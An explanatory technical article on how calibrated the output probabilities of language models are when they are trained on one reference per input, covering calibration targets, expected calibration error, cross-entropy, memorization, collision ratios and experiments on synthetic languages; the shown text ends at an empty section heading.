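# Calibration of probabilities in language models trained on single reference outputs

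## What it means for a text generator's probabilities to be calibrated

Given an input, such as a sentence to translate or an article to summarize, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and chooses among outputs according to those probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and the frequencies of the events they refer to. The idea comes from forecasting. If rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. With generated text, it is less clear which event a probability refers to. Most inputs have many good outputs, and a probability of 0.4 for one translation could refer to how often translators write it or to whether it is correct.

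Developers usually train these models on one output per input, so a model has to estimate the probabilities of all the other good outputs from what it learns across inputs.

### From tokens to whole outputs

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives its sequence probability. For an input x and an output y with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

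$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}).$$

The last token is a special end marker, which separates a finished short output from the beginning of a longer one.

Suppose that translators would render the German sentence "Das Geschäft ist heute geschlossen" into English in only four ways: 40% would write "The shop is closed today" (A), 30% "The store is closed today" (B), 20% "The shop is shut today" (C) and 10% "Today the shop is closed" (D). These shares, which are invented and much simpler than real ones, are the target distribution, meaning the probability of each output for a given input in the population that the model imitates. If we count words as tokens, a model that matched this distribution would start with "The" with probability 0.9, then continue with "shop" with probability 2/3. After "The shop is", it would produce "closed"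 with probability 2/3. The other words of A would each have probability 1, so the probability of the whole sentence would be 0.9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.4.

Acceptable summaries can vary more than acceptable translations. Suppose a town council votes to close a bridge for six months of repairs, at a cost of two million pounds, while local shopkeepers protest. One editor's single-sentence summary leads with the closure and another's with the cost. Both are accurate, but unlike the four translations, they differ in meaning.

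Datasets mostly omit this variety. Baan, Fernández and colleagues observe in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) that collections of labelled text tend to record one annotation per item. Collections of translations and summaries also commonly store one output per input. A reference is an output provided with an input as a correct or human-written answer, for training or testing. In single-reference training, each input appears with exactly one target output. For the German sentence, the dataset might contain B, with no sign that A is more common or that C and D exist.

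The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed tokens. It is used both in pretraining, on very large amounts of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on pairs of inputs and target outputs. This loss makes calibration a reasonable hope because, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. For the shop sentence, a model with the true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.28 per translation. The expected loss rises to 1.39 with equal probabilities of 0.25, and to 1.52 with an overcommitted 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. But the expected loss is an average over endless references from the target distribution, and a training set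 with one reference per input is far from that.

A trained model still needs a rule for choosing tokens. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs of the ideal model would yield A in 40% of cases. Taking the most likely token at every step yields A every time. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it toward the most likely token, and higher values flatten it. At 0.5 the four translations get 0.63, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.01. At 2 they get 0.26, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.25, so B becomes more likely than A. This happens because temperature acts on each token separately, and after "The" the model makes two uncertain choices to reach A but only one to reach B. Temperature therefore gives less precise control over whole outputs than over single tokens.

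### Rain forecasts and expected calibration error

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) matched almost 13 million rain forecasts against two years of observations at 734 American weather stations. It defines forecasts as well calibrated if, for every probability f, rain follows a fraction f of the forecasts of f. Most of the National Weather Service's forecasts missed that standard. In the warm season, its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 16%, and it rained 22% of the time. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the service's website generally did not show chances of 0% or 10%, and the study counted a missing number as 0%. A forecaster who gives rain too little probability is underconfident about rain, and one who gives it too much is overconfident. The same terms apply to a model that gives an output, or a set of outputs, too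 little or too much probability.

A reliability diagram shows such errors. On its *Probability Verification* page, NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, sorts forecasts into bins 10 percentage points wide and plots the observed frequency of rain in each bin against the forecast probability. Perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal. In 2017, Guo and colleagues drew the same diagram for neural networks that classify images, plotting the share of correct answers against confidence, which is the probability the network gives to its top answer. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. A 110-layer network was well below the diagonal, while a 5-layer design from the 1990s stayed close to it.

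Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number that fall into bin m, acc is the share of those that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
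|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. The weights account for differences in bin size, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Without them, a bin with two answers would count as much as a bin with fifty.

The model in the table is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but one cannot tell from its ECE of 0.09 which error dominates. ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates what else ECE can miss with ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, although it cannot tell one animal from another. Similarly, a forecaster who announces the long-run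 average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but of little use.

The most serious limitation of ECE for generated text is that it evaluates only the top answer. A model that correctly gives A a probability of 0.4 but spreads the other 0.6 over gibberish has the same confidence in A as a model that matches the translators exactly.

### Four things the probabilities could match

Rain either falls or it does not, so nobody disputes what a rain forecast should match. Text offers at least four candidates, and they ask for quite different numbers in the shop example:

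| What the probabilities should match | Values for A, B, C and D | Measurements that use this target |
|---|---|---|
| How often people produce each output | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Distance from a target distribution, comparison with several references, collision ratio |
| Equal weight on every valid output | 0.25 each | Entropy, number of distinct outputs |
| An order by quality | Any values in the right order | Agreement between rankings |
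| The chance that an output is right | 1 each, if all four are correct | ECE, semantic calibration |

Cross-entropy training pushes a model's probabilities toward human frequencies, and agreement between the two is called distributional calibration. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) measures it with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human ones. The distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. The overcommitted model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.3 from the translators' frequencies.

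A study that can only draw samples can use the collision ratio, which is how often two independent model outputs match divided by how often two independent outputs from the target distribution match. Two translators agree word for word with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and two outputs of the overcommitted model match with probability 0.52, so the ratio is 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too wide. Mode collapse is concentration on fewer alternatives than the target distribution has, and over-dispersion is the spread of probability more widely than in the target distribution.

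Giving every valid output equal probability is the natural target when someone asks for a die roll or a varied set of made-up biographies. It is less natural for other requests, such as a random English first name. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested that request in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, and Mistral-7B-Instruct chose Avery 40 times more often than the American population would suggest. The size of the error depends on whether the target is equal probability for every name or the frequencies in birth records. They used birth records for names and equal probability for numbers from one to ten. Where they could not list all the valid outputs, they reported entropy, which is highest when outputs are equally likely, and coverage, the number of distinct outputs in a fixed number of samples.

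More recently, *Sample What You Say* (2026) allowed for both options by training models to follow whatever distribution the prompt states. In one task, the prompt names a parent and its children and asks for a random pair of siblings, so the model has to work out the valid pairs. The median share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws was 0.71 before training and 0.93 after. However, equal weights can be wrong when judged against human frequencies. On the shop sentence, they give a collision ratio of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, which means they are over-dispersed.

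Ranking outputs by quality requires less than calibration does, because only the order of the probabilities matters. Sequence likelihood calibration, which Geng, Wang and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration* (2023), adjusts a model so that outputs more similar to the reference get higher sequence probabilities. If the order of four translations is A, B, C, D, then probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy it, and so do 0.97, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. If an editor instead thinks D is the best English of the four, D should rank first, even though few translators write it.

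Probabilities in a distribution over wordings must sum to 1, so they cannot all equal each wording's chance of being correct. All four translations are correct, so each would get a probability of 1, and the four would sum to 4. One way to avoid this is to add the probabilities of all wordings of the same answer and use the total as the confidence in that answer. Correctness calibration is agreement between the confidence attached to an answer and how often answers with that confidence are right. Semantic calibration is correctness calibration applied to these totals. The bridge summaries differ in content, so they would still fall into several groups, all of them accurate.

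People commonly explain calibration by saying that an event with a model probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. This wording doesn't specify which of these targets is meant. Baan and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper that "event" can mean either that a person picks a certain label or that the model's own label is right.

### When the targets disagree

The probabilities that best imitate people can differ from those that make a model right most often. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's preferred answer has a 70% chance of being right and is also the one 70% of people give. To imitate people, the model should give that answer 70% of the time, but to be right as often as possible, it should always give it. Always giving it makes the model right with probability 0.7, while sampling in proportion to the odds makes it right with probability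 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned A in all 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did have an effect. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

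Always answering A would be sensible if the model had to guess the next draw, but it clearly fails here because the task was to produce draws. Raising the temperature helps little. On some targets, the gap between the two highest scores exceeded 14, which puts the odds at over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the developer interface allows a maximum of 2.

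Jang and colleagues also compared three open models before and after instruction tuning. Averaged over five target distributions, the untuned versions were off by a total variation distance of about 0.2, and the tuned versions by 0.34 to 0.54. However, the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, which its untuned version missed by 0.15.

The 2022 study by Baan and colleagues shows the same conflict in how calibration is measured. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and built an artificial classifier whose probabilities were exactly the human vote shares. Its top answer always agreed with the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was much lower because people disagreed. This gave it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real classifier of the period, had a better ECE of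 0.14 with an accuracy of 74%. After the researchers adjusted RoBERTa's temperature, its ECE fell to 0.03, while its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Using ECE to choose a model of human judgement would therefore have favoured RoBERTa over the classifier that matched the human votes exactly.

These results come from three fixed labels and an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to text. A model that matches the translators gives its top output, A, a probability of 0.4. If the test compares A with one reference from a randomly chosen translator, A matches 40% of the time, and the model is perfectly calibrated. If A counts as correct when it is the most common translation, or merely an acceptable one, it is correct every time, and the same model looks underconfident by 0.6. Human frequencies therefore equal the chance of being right when "right" means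 matching one random human output, but not when a majority vote or a judge who accepts every valid output decides.

### Whether generation probabilities express beliefs

Wagner and Abend (2026) warn in *Express Your Doubts* that a model's probability of generating a statement is not the probability that the statement is true. Their argument depends on distinguishing between estimating a distribution, which means reproducing the frequencies in some data, and predicting a response, which means returning the one output that will score best.

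Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that completes ordinary sentences about the coin will produce "heads" as often as writers do, and writers may favour the word for reasons unrelated to the coin. A model that has to predict a toss should answer "heads" every time. Neither frequency measures the coin's bias. To get the bias, one has to ask the model for it, so that it writes a probability such as "70%" as its output. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and recommend it for all probabilities about the world.

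The probability of a text can differ from the probability of the event it describes for two further reasons. First, people tend to leave out what is obvious. Writers seldom call a banana yellow, so language models have associated bananas with green. Second, the probability of a single event is split among its possible wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

Wagner and Abend argue that training adds to the problem. Pretraining estimates a distribution, but supervised fine-tuning imitates responses selected for being helpful, and reward-based training scores one output at a time. The highest reward therefore goes to a model that puts all its probability on its best response, though developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. Many studies report that tuned models are overconfident. Wagner and Abend regard that finding as a category error,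 because a model that always gives its best guess does so with probability 1, however likely the guess is to be right.

Wagner and Abend also object to using human frequencies as a target. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that samples from the population's views will say so in one conversation out of ten. They would rather have one response that reports the disagreement. This argument is persuasive for claims of fact, but much less so for translation or summarization, where all the alternatives are acceptable and sampling misleads nobody. They treat open-ended writing, such as stories, as a case for estimating a distribution. They also acknowledge that their remedy is limited, because the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated and listing alternatives with probabilities becomes impractical when each alternative is a page long.

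Their argument shows that generation probabilities need not track the truth, but in practice those of base models, which have had only pretraining, often do. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models are well calibrated on short factual questions once the probabilities of each answer's different wordings are added up, and that reward-based tuning and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. They attribute the calibration to the training loss. If a model gives its answers 70% probability where only 60% are right, it could lower its cross-entropy by shifting some probability away from them, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

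Both papers thus predict calibration problems after reward-based tuning, and they differ mainly over base models. For base models, the measurements favour Nakkiran and colleagues, at least for questions with short answers. Wagner and Abend are still right about how a model ought to respond. A reliable 70% probability for an answer, estimated from many samples, is useful, but it doesn't justify giving the other answer 30% of the time.

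## Why one target per input distorts the probabilities

A model trained on one reference per input can, in principle, still learn the right probabilities. With unlimited data and references drawn at random from the target distribution, the usual loss would lead a sufficiently flexible model to the right probability for every valid output, including outputs that the dataset never pairs with that input. Real training falls short of these conditions in several ways, some of which make the model's distribution too narrow and others too wide.

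### Why one random reference can be enough

A scoring rule grades a forecast after the outcome is known. Under the standard definition, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) sets out, a rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The logarithmic loss behind cross-entropy is strictly proper. To see why, write p for the target distribution and q for the model's distribution. The expected loss on an input x splits into two parts:

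$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[-\log q(y \mid x)\bigr] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the entropy of the target distribution, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For the shop sentence, the entropy is 1.28 and the overcommitted model's expected loss is 1.52, so its KL divergence is 0.24.

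This argument does not require several references for the same input. Training aims to minimize the expected loss averaged over inputs, and the loss on a randomly drawn input with one randomly drawn reference is an unbiased estimate of that average. Suppose a dataset contains many German sentences about a "Geschäft", each with one translation, and about a third of the translations use "store". A model that treats the sentences alike can learn this proportion even though each sentence has only one translation.

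The model's calibration therefore depends on how well it generalizes from one input to another. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) described the ideal as having many targets for each input, so that their relative frequencies would calibrate the model. With only one target, they noted, the model has to rely on generalization alone.

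*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar inputs can stand in for extra references, using a dataset with four paraphrases of each prompt and four valid responses. A model fine-tuned on one prompt and one response per item had a loss of 1.691 on held-out references. Training on four responses to the same prompt reduced this to 1.622, and training on four paraphrases with a different response each reduced it to 1.616, so the paraphrases worked just as well. However, four paraphrases with nearly identical responses reduced the loss to 1.630, so most of the gain may have come from having four times as many training pairs rather than from the variety of the responses.

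### What one training step does

At each position in the reference, the loss is −log q_y, where y is the observed token and q is the softmax of the model's scores z. Its derivative with respect to the score of any token a is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q_y)}{\partial z_a} = q_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y].$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each token's score is the predicted probability minus the one-hot target, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the observed token's score rises and every other score falls in proportion to the token's current probability. The scores of plausible alternatives therefore fall the most, while those of nonsense words hardly move because their probabilities are already close to zero. Suppose the model already has the right probabilities after "The", with 2/3 for "shop"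 and 1/3 for "store", and the reference has "store". The step raises the score of "store" and lowers that of "shop", although most translators would write "shop".

Over many random references, these pushes cancel. The reference has "shop" two thirds of the time, and the derivative for that word is then 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The rest of the time it is +2/3, so the average is zero. In general, the average derivative for a word is q − p, where q is the model's probability and p is the target probability, so it is zero for every word exactly when the model matches the target distribution.

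Training with cross-entropy on one reference lowers the probability of valid alternatives, but an alternative regains probability whenever another reference, for the same input or a similar one, contains it. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) expresses the common view that cross-entropy makes a model converge quickly along the single reference path, which leads to mode collapse. This is true of a model trained repeatedly on the same pair, but not of cross-entropy in general.

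*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) tracked these effects in small models from 2023 and 2024, trained for several passes over 5,000 prompts with one preferred response each. On 500 of the training prompts, the probability of the reference rose throughout, while the probabilities of its rephrasings rose at first and later fell. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects. A training step toward the reference also raises the probabilities of similar outputs, because they depend on the same parameters. But probabilities must sum to one, so raising the reference's probability also tends to lower that of every other output. As the reference's probability approaches one, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

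Ungrammatical strings, which have little in common with the reference, lost probability from the start. Responses to other training prompts gained probability throughout training, even when Ren paired them with the wrong prompt, so at least one kind of bad output became more likely along with the reference. These curves show only the direction of change, so a rephrasing that loses probability could be moving toward its correct value or away from it.

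### Repeated passes and memorization

The argument from strict properness concerns the expected loss over the whole target distribution, while training minimizes the average loss over a finite dataset. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that this amounts to fitting the empirical distribution, which is the frequencies in the dataset. If no input occurs twice, the empirical distribution gives every reference a probability of 1. A model flexible enough to memorize the pairs can reach a training loss of zero, and it then gives no probability to any other translation of a training sentence.

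A finite dataset also causes errors without memorization. If only ten training sentences allow either "shop" or "store", the share of "store" among their references will typically differ from one third by about 15 percentage points. A model that learns the proportion from these ten sentences will have the same error, which could go in either direction.

Repeated passes over the same data bring the model closer to memorization. During the first pass, each step uses a pair the model has not been trained on, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. Later passes raise the probability of the same target for each input again, with no newly sampled target to counteract the increase. In the 2025 study *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ordinary fine-tuning ran for about ten passes, and the entropy of the model's predictions dropped markedly after each one. The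 drops are consistent with memorization, but determining whether the entropy ended up too low would require comparing it with the entropy of the target distribution.

A smaller dataset has fewer similar inputs whose targets could supply the missing alternatives. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) describes the neglect of plausible outputs as a problem of relatively small fine-tuning sets.

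### Leakage to nearby strings

A model that cannot memorize perfectly makes a different error, giving some probability to strings that resemble the references but that nobody would write. This happens because similar inputs and similar sentence beginnings produce similar scores, and the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) replaced a known share of German reference translations with copies of the English source sentences, trained an older type of translation model on the result and sampled from it. When copies were rare in the training data, the model produced too few exact copies. It also produced partial copies, which the training data did not contain, and exact and partial copies together occurred at about the same rate as copies in the training data. The model had learned how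 often to copy, but spread that probability over similar strings. Ott and colleagues suspected that smooth functions cannot concentrate probability on a single string without also giving some to similar ones, but they did not test this explanation.

Recent models can have both errors at once. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined the next-token probabilities of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. A few valid tokens had most of the probability, and the long tail interleaved valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature took probability from the leading tokens, but much of it went to invalid tokens instead of the rare valid ones. The study found the same two problems across 14 models.

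Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity against a standard that gives every valid output equal probability. Some of the concentration they find on the most likely outputs could therefore be correct if the standard were how often people produce each output. The probability on invalid outputs in the tail is an error by either standard. Because they studied finished models, they cannot separate the effect of single references from that of other parts of training.

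### References that are not random draws

If the references come from the wrong distribution, even unlimited data would not correct the model's probabilities. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only when the model matches the distribution of the references, so the model would learn that distribution instead of the right one.

Some of these departures are accidents of data collection. Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard translation datasets had a "translation" that largely copied the source. A model that matched such data perfectly would copy about as often. For a long sentence, the copy could then be the most likely output, because there are so many good translations that each may have a probability below 1%.

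Deliberate selection can shift the target much further. Developers often generate several candidate responses and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a program that rates quality. Amin and colleagues prove that if one kind of response dominates the top of the reward range, a larger pool of candidates moves the training signal toward that kind alone. Suppose a tenth of translators write D, and an editor who prefers D keeps it whenever any translator writes it. D becomes the reference 34% of the time with four translators, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. This is a sensible way to train a system that should produce the editor's favourite, but the resulting probabilities cannot match how often translators write each version.

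### How one habit produces opposite errors

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, derive a formula that shows how these influences combine in the collision ratio. Treat p and q as lists of probabilities for a given input. The chance that two independent model outputs match is the sum of the squared probabilities, C(q) = ‖q‖². Now imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh dataset. The fitted q varies from run to run, and its average is p + b, where b is the bias. For any random vector, the average squared length equals the squared length of the average plus the total variance, so

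$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] = \|p + b\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q) = C(p) + 2\,p \cdot b + \|b\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

Here Var(q) is the sum of the variances of the individual probabilities. Dividing by C(p) gives the expected collision ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)}$$

Variance and squared bias cannot be negative, so they can only raise the ratio, toward mode collapse. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, can have either sign. It is negative when the average model takes probability away from outputs that are likely under the target distribution. They state the formula for single tokens, but the same algebra applies to whole outputs.

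Three imaginary models of the shop sentence show how the terms trade off. The first memorizes one random reference. The second and third each give half their probability to the memorized reference. The second spreads the other half evenly over the four valid translations, while the third spreads it evenly over a vast number of strings, nearly all of them gibberish. C(p) is 0.30 for all three.

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | C(q) | Collision ratio |
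|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes one draw | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 3.33 |
| Half memorized, half uniform over four | 0.175 | 0.0125 | −0.050 | 0.4375 | 1.46 |
| Half memorized, half uniform over very many | 0.175 | 0.075 | −0.300 | 0.250 | 0.83 |

The pure memorizer has no bias, so all of its excess comes from variance. In 40% of the training runs it gives A a probability of 1, in 30% it gives B a probability of 1, and so on. Its average over runs is therefore exactly right, even though every single run is badly wrong.

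All three models memorize a single draw, but the third is over-dispersed because of where its remaining probability goes. It is overconfident about its reference, which gets 0.5 when no translation should get more than 0.4, and underconfident about the other three valid translations, which get almost nothing. The collision ratio can hide these errors. If the third model put about 55% of its probability on the memorized reference and 45% on gibberish, its ratio would be 1 and it would look perfectly calibrated.

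When fine-tuning begins, the alignment term equals 2(p · q₀ − C(p)), where q₀ is the model's starting distribution. A model that starts with the overcommitted probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an alignment of +0.08, and one that starts uniform over a huge number of strings has an alignment of about −0.60. The sign can change during training, as it did in one of the two synthetic languages on which Skobelev and colleagues tested the formula.

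### What a low loss guarantees

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

$$\bigl|C(q) - C(p)\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof uses pairs of independent outputs. The probability that the two outputs in a pair match can differ between two distributions of pairs by at most their total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. That divergence is twice the divergence between the distributions of single outputs, so the limit is the square root of the single-output divergence.

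The expected loss equals the entropy of the target distribution plus the KL divergence, so as a model's loss approaches its minimum, its collision probability must approach the correct value. This holds for every training method. Mode collapse is therefore avoidable in a model that fits the target distribution well. For the overcommitted model, the bound allows a gap of √0.24, or 0.49, and the actual gap is 0.22.

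The guarantee is harder to apply, because single references are not enough to measure the KL divergence. The loss on held-out references estimates only the sum of the divergence and the entropy, so a loss of 1.52 could come from the overcommitted model of the shop sentence or from a perfect model of a sentence with more varied translations.

The bound is also weaker for longer outputs, because the KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. For 100-token summaries, an average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 1, and the bound then allows any gap between 0 and 1.

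The bound constrains the collision ratio even less for open-ended text, because it limits the difference between two probabilities that may both be tiny. If an article had a million equally likely summaries, two editors would write the same one once in a million times, and the bound could guarantee a ratio within 10% of the correct value only if the KL divergence were below 10⁻¹⁴. The result therefore explains why better fitting must eventually help, but it gives little idea of how well calibrated a particular summarizer is.

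### How token errors compound

A sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small errors in the same direction compound. If a model's probability is 5% too low on each of 20 tokens, the whole output gets 36% of its correct probability (0.95²⁰). A reliability diagram for single tokens would hardly show the problem, since a token whose correct probability is 0.40 would get 0.38. The missing probability goes to strings that differ from the output in at least one token. If the probability of every token is 5% too high instead, the output gets 2.65 times its correct probability.

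Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If ten token probabilities are 5% too low and ten are 5% too high, the sequence probability is 97.5% of the correct value. Compounding is therefore most harmful when the errors are systematic, such as when a little probability leaks at every step or the model consistently favors the more common word.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that a small average divergence per word does little, in the worst case, to stop the variety of long generated texts from drifting. They also found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had in effect about 24 plausible next words at each step on real text, but 61 in its own long generations. A likely contributor is exposure bias, which Zhao and colleagues describe as noisier probability estimates once a model's own output has moved away from the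 text it saw in training.

GPT-2's error was over-dispersion. A common remedy is to discard the less likely tokens at each step and sample from the rest, but over many steps this can cause the opposite error. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider positions where any cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid tokens also removes a fixed share of the valid continuations. They prove that if almost all outputs must be valid, the share of valid outputs the model can produce shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions. If each cutoff removes 10% of the valid continuations, only about 12% of the valid outputs remain after 20 positions.

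## Experiments where the true probabilities are known

Nobody knows how likely an English speaker is to write a given sentence. Except in special cases such as a die roll, where the distribution can be calculated, researchers can only estimate a target distribution from a limited number of human outputs. To avoid this problem, they can use an artificial language, defined as the text that one language model generates. They sample a dataset from that model and train a second model on it. Because the first model assigns every string an exact probability, they can compare the two models' probabilities for each string.

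This setup has no separate inputs, but it resembles single-reference training because most sentence beginnings longer than a few words occur only once in the dataset, with one continuation.

### How the 2022 experiment worked

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built their language from GPT2-medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2. They trained it from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and sampled from it at temperature 0.85 to bring its entropy closer to that of natural language. One of the sampled sentences, "so what's going to happen?", has a probability of about one in 36 million. A longer one, about fisheries and a global financial crisis, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

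They then trained new models on a million sampled sentences. These were GPT-2 models of different sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. For most of the experiments they kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on separate validation text. Finally they drew 500,000 new test sentences and computed an error for each:

$$\mathrm{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

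Here p_L is the sentence's probability under the generator and p_M is its probability under the trained model. An error of zero means that the two are equal, −0.69 means that the model gives the sentence half its true probability, and a positive error means that the model gives it too much.

Averaged over text drawn from the language, the error equals minus the KL divergence from p_L to p_M, so it is negative for any imperfect model. In the shop example, it is −0.24 for the overcommitted model and −0.11 for the model that gives each translation 0.25. The first model's distribution is too narrow and the second's is too wide, but both underestimate the translations' probabilities on average. The more informative results are therefore the sentences with the largest errors and the strings that receive the missing probability.

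### Which strings lose probability and which gain it

The trained models gave most test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. GPT2-medium did slightly better than GPT2-small, but usually by less than the statistical uncertainty. LeBrun and colleagues found that small token errors, multiplied over many tokens, could not explain all of the pattern, because the error on long sentences was larger than the average error per token times the number of tokens.

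There was no matching overestimate for common sentences. This is evidence against simple sharpening, in which a model shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones, as the overcommitted model does.

To look for the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues made 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens. They scored the string after every edit, 15 million strings in all. GPT2-medium's probabilities were about right for lightly edited strings and too high for heavily edited ones. It also overestimated the probability of strings of randomly chosen tokens. The researchers concluded that such models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible strings.

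The edits show that the model overestimates the probability of some bad strings, but not that most of the missing probability went to them. The error is a ratio, so a string whose probability rises from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ has an enormous error but still receives almost no probability. A more direct check would be to sample from the trained model and score its outputs with the generator, since those are the strings to which the model assigns its probability.

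A further experiment does support the conclusion about spreading. The researchers made four languages by sampling from the generator at temperatures of 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, and trained a GPT2-medium on a million sentences from each. The errors were worse for the low-temperature languages, whose probability is concentrated on fewer strings, as expected if the model puts too much probability on implausible strings.

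### What more data changes

In the next test, every pass used 500,000 fresh sentences, for a total of 30 million. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On validation text, GPT2-medium's perplexity was 21.6, compared with 25.4 after training on the fixed million. The LSTM's perplexity improved much less, from 36.5 to 35.0.

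These models almost never trained on the same sentence twice, so repeated passes over the data cannot explain why they still underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences. The plateau might reflect the models' size or how the researchers trained them, so it does not prove that more data would never help.

Pretraining on real text helped more than extra samples did. LeBrun and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained GPT2-medium on the fixed set of one million sentences, and it reached a perplexity of 20.9, slightly better than a model trained from scratch on 30 million sentences. It still underestimated the probabilities of most test sentences, and the underestimation was worst for rare sentences.

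### Training sentences and unseen sentences

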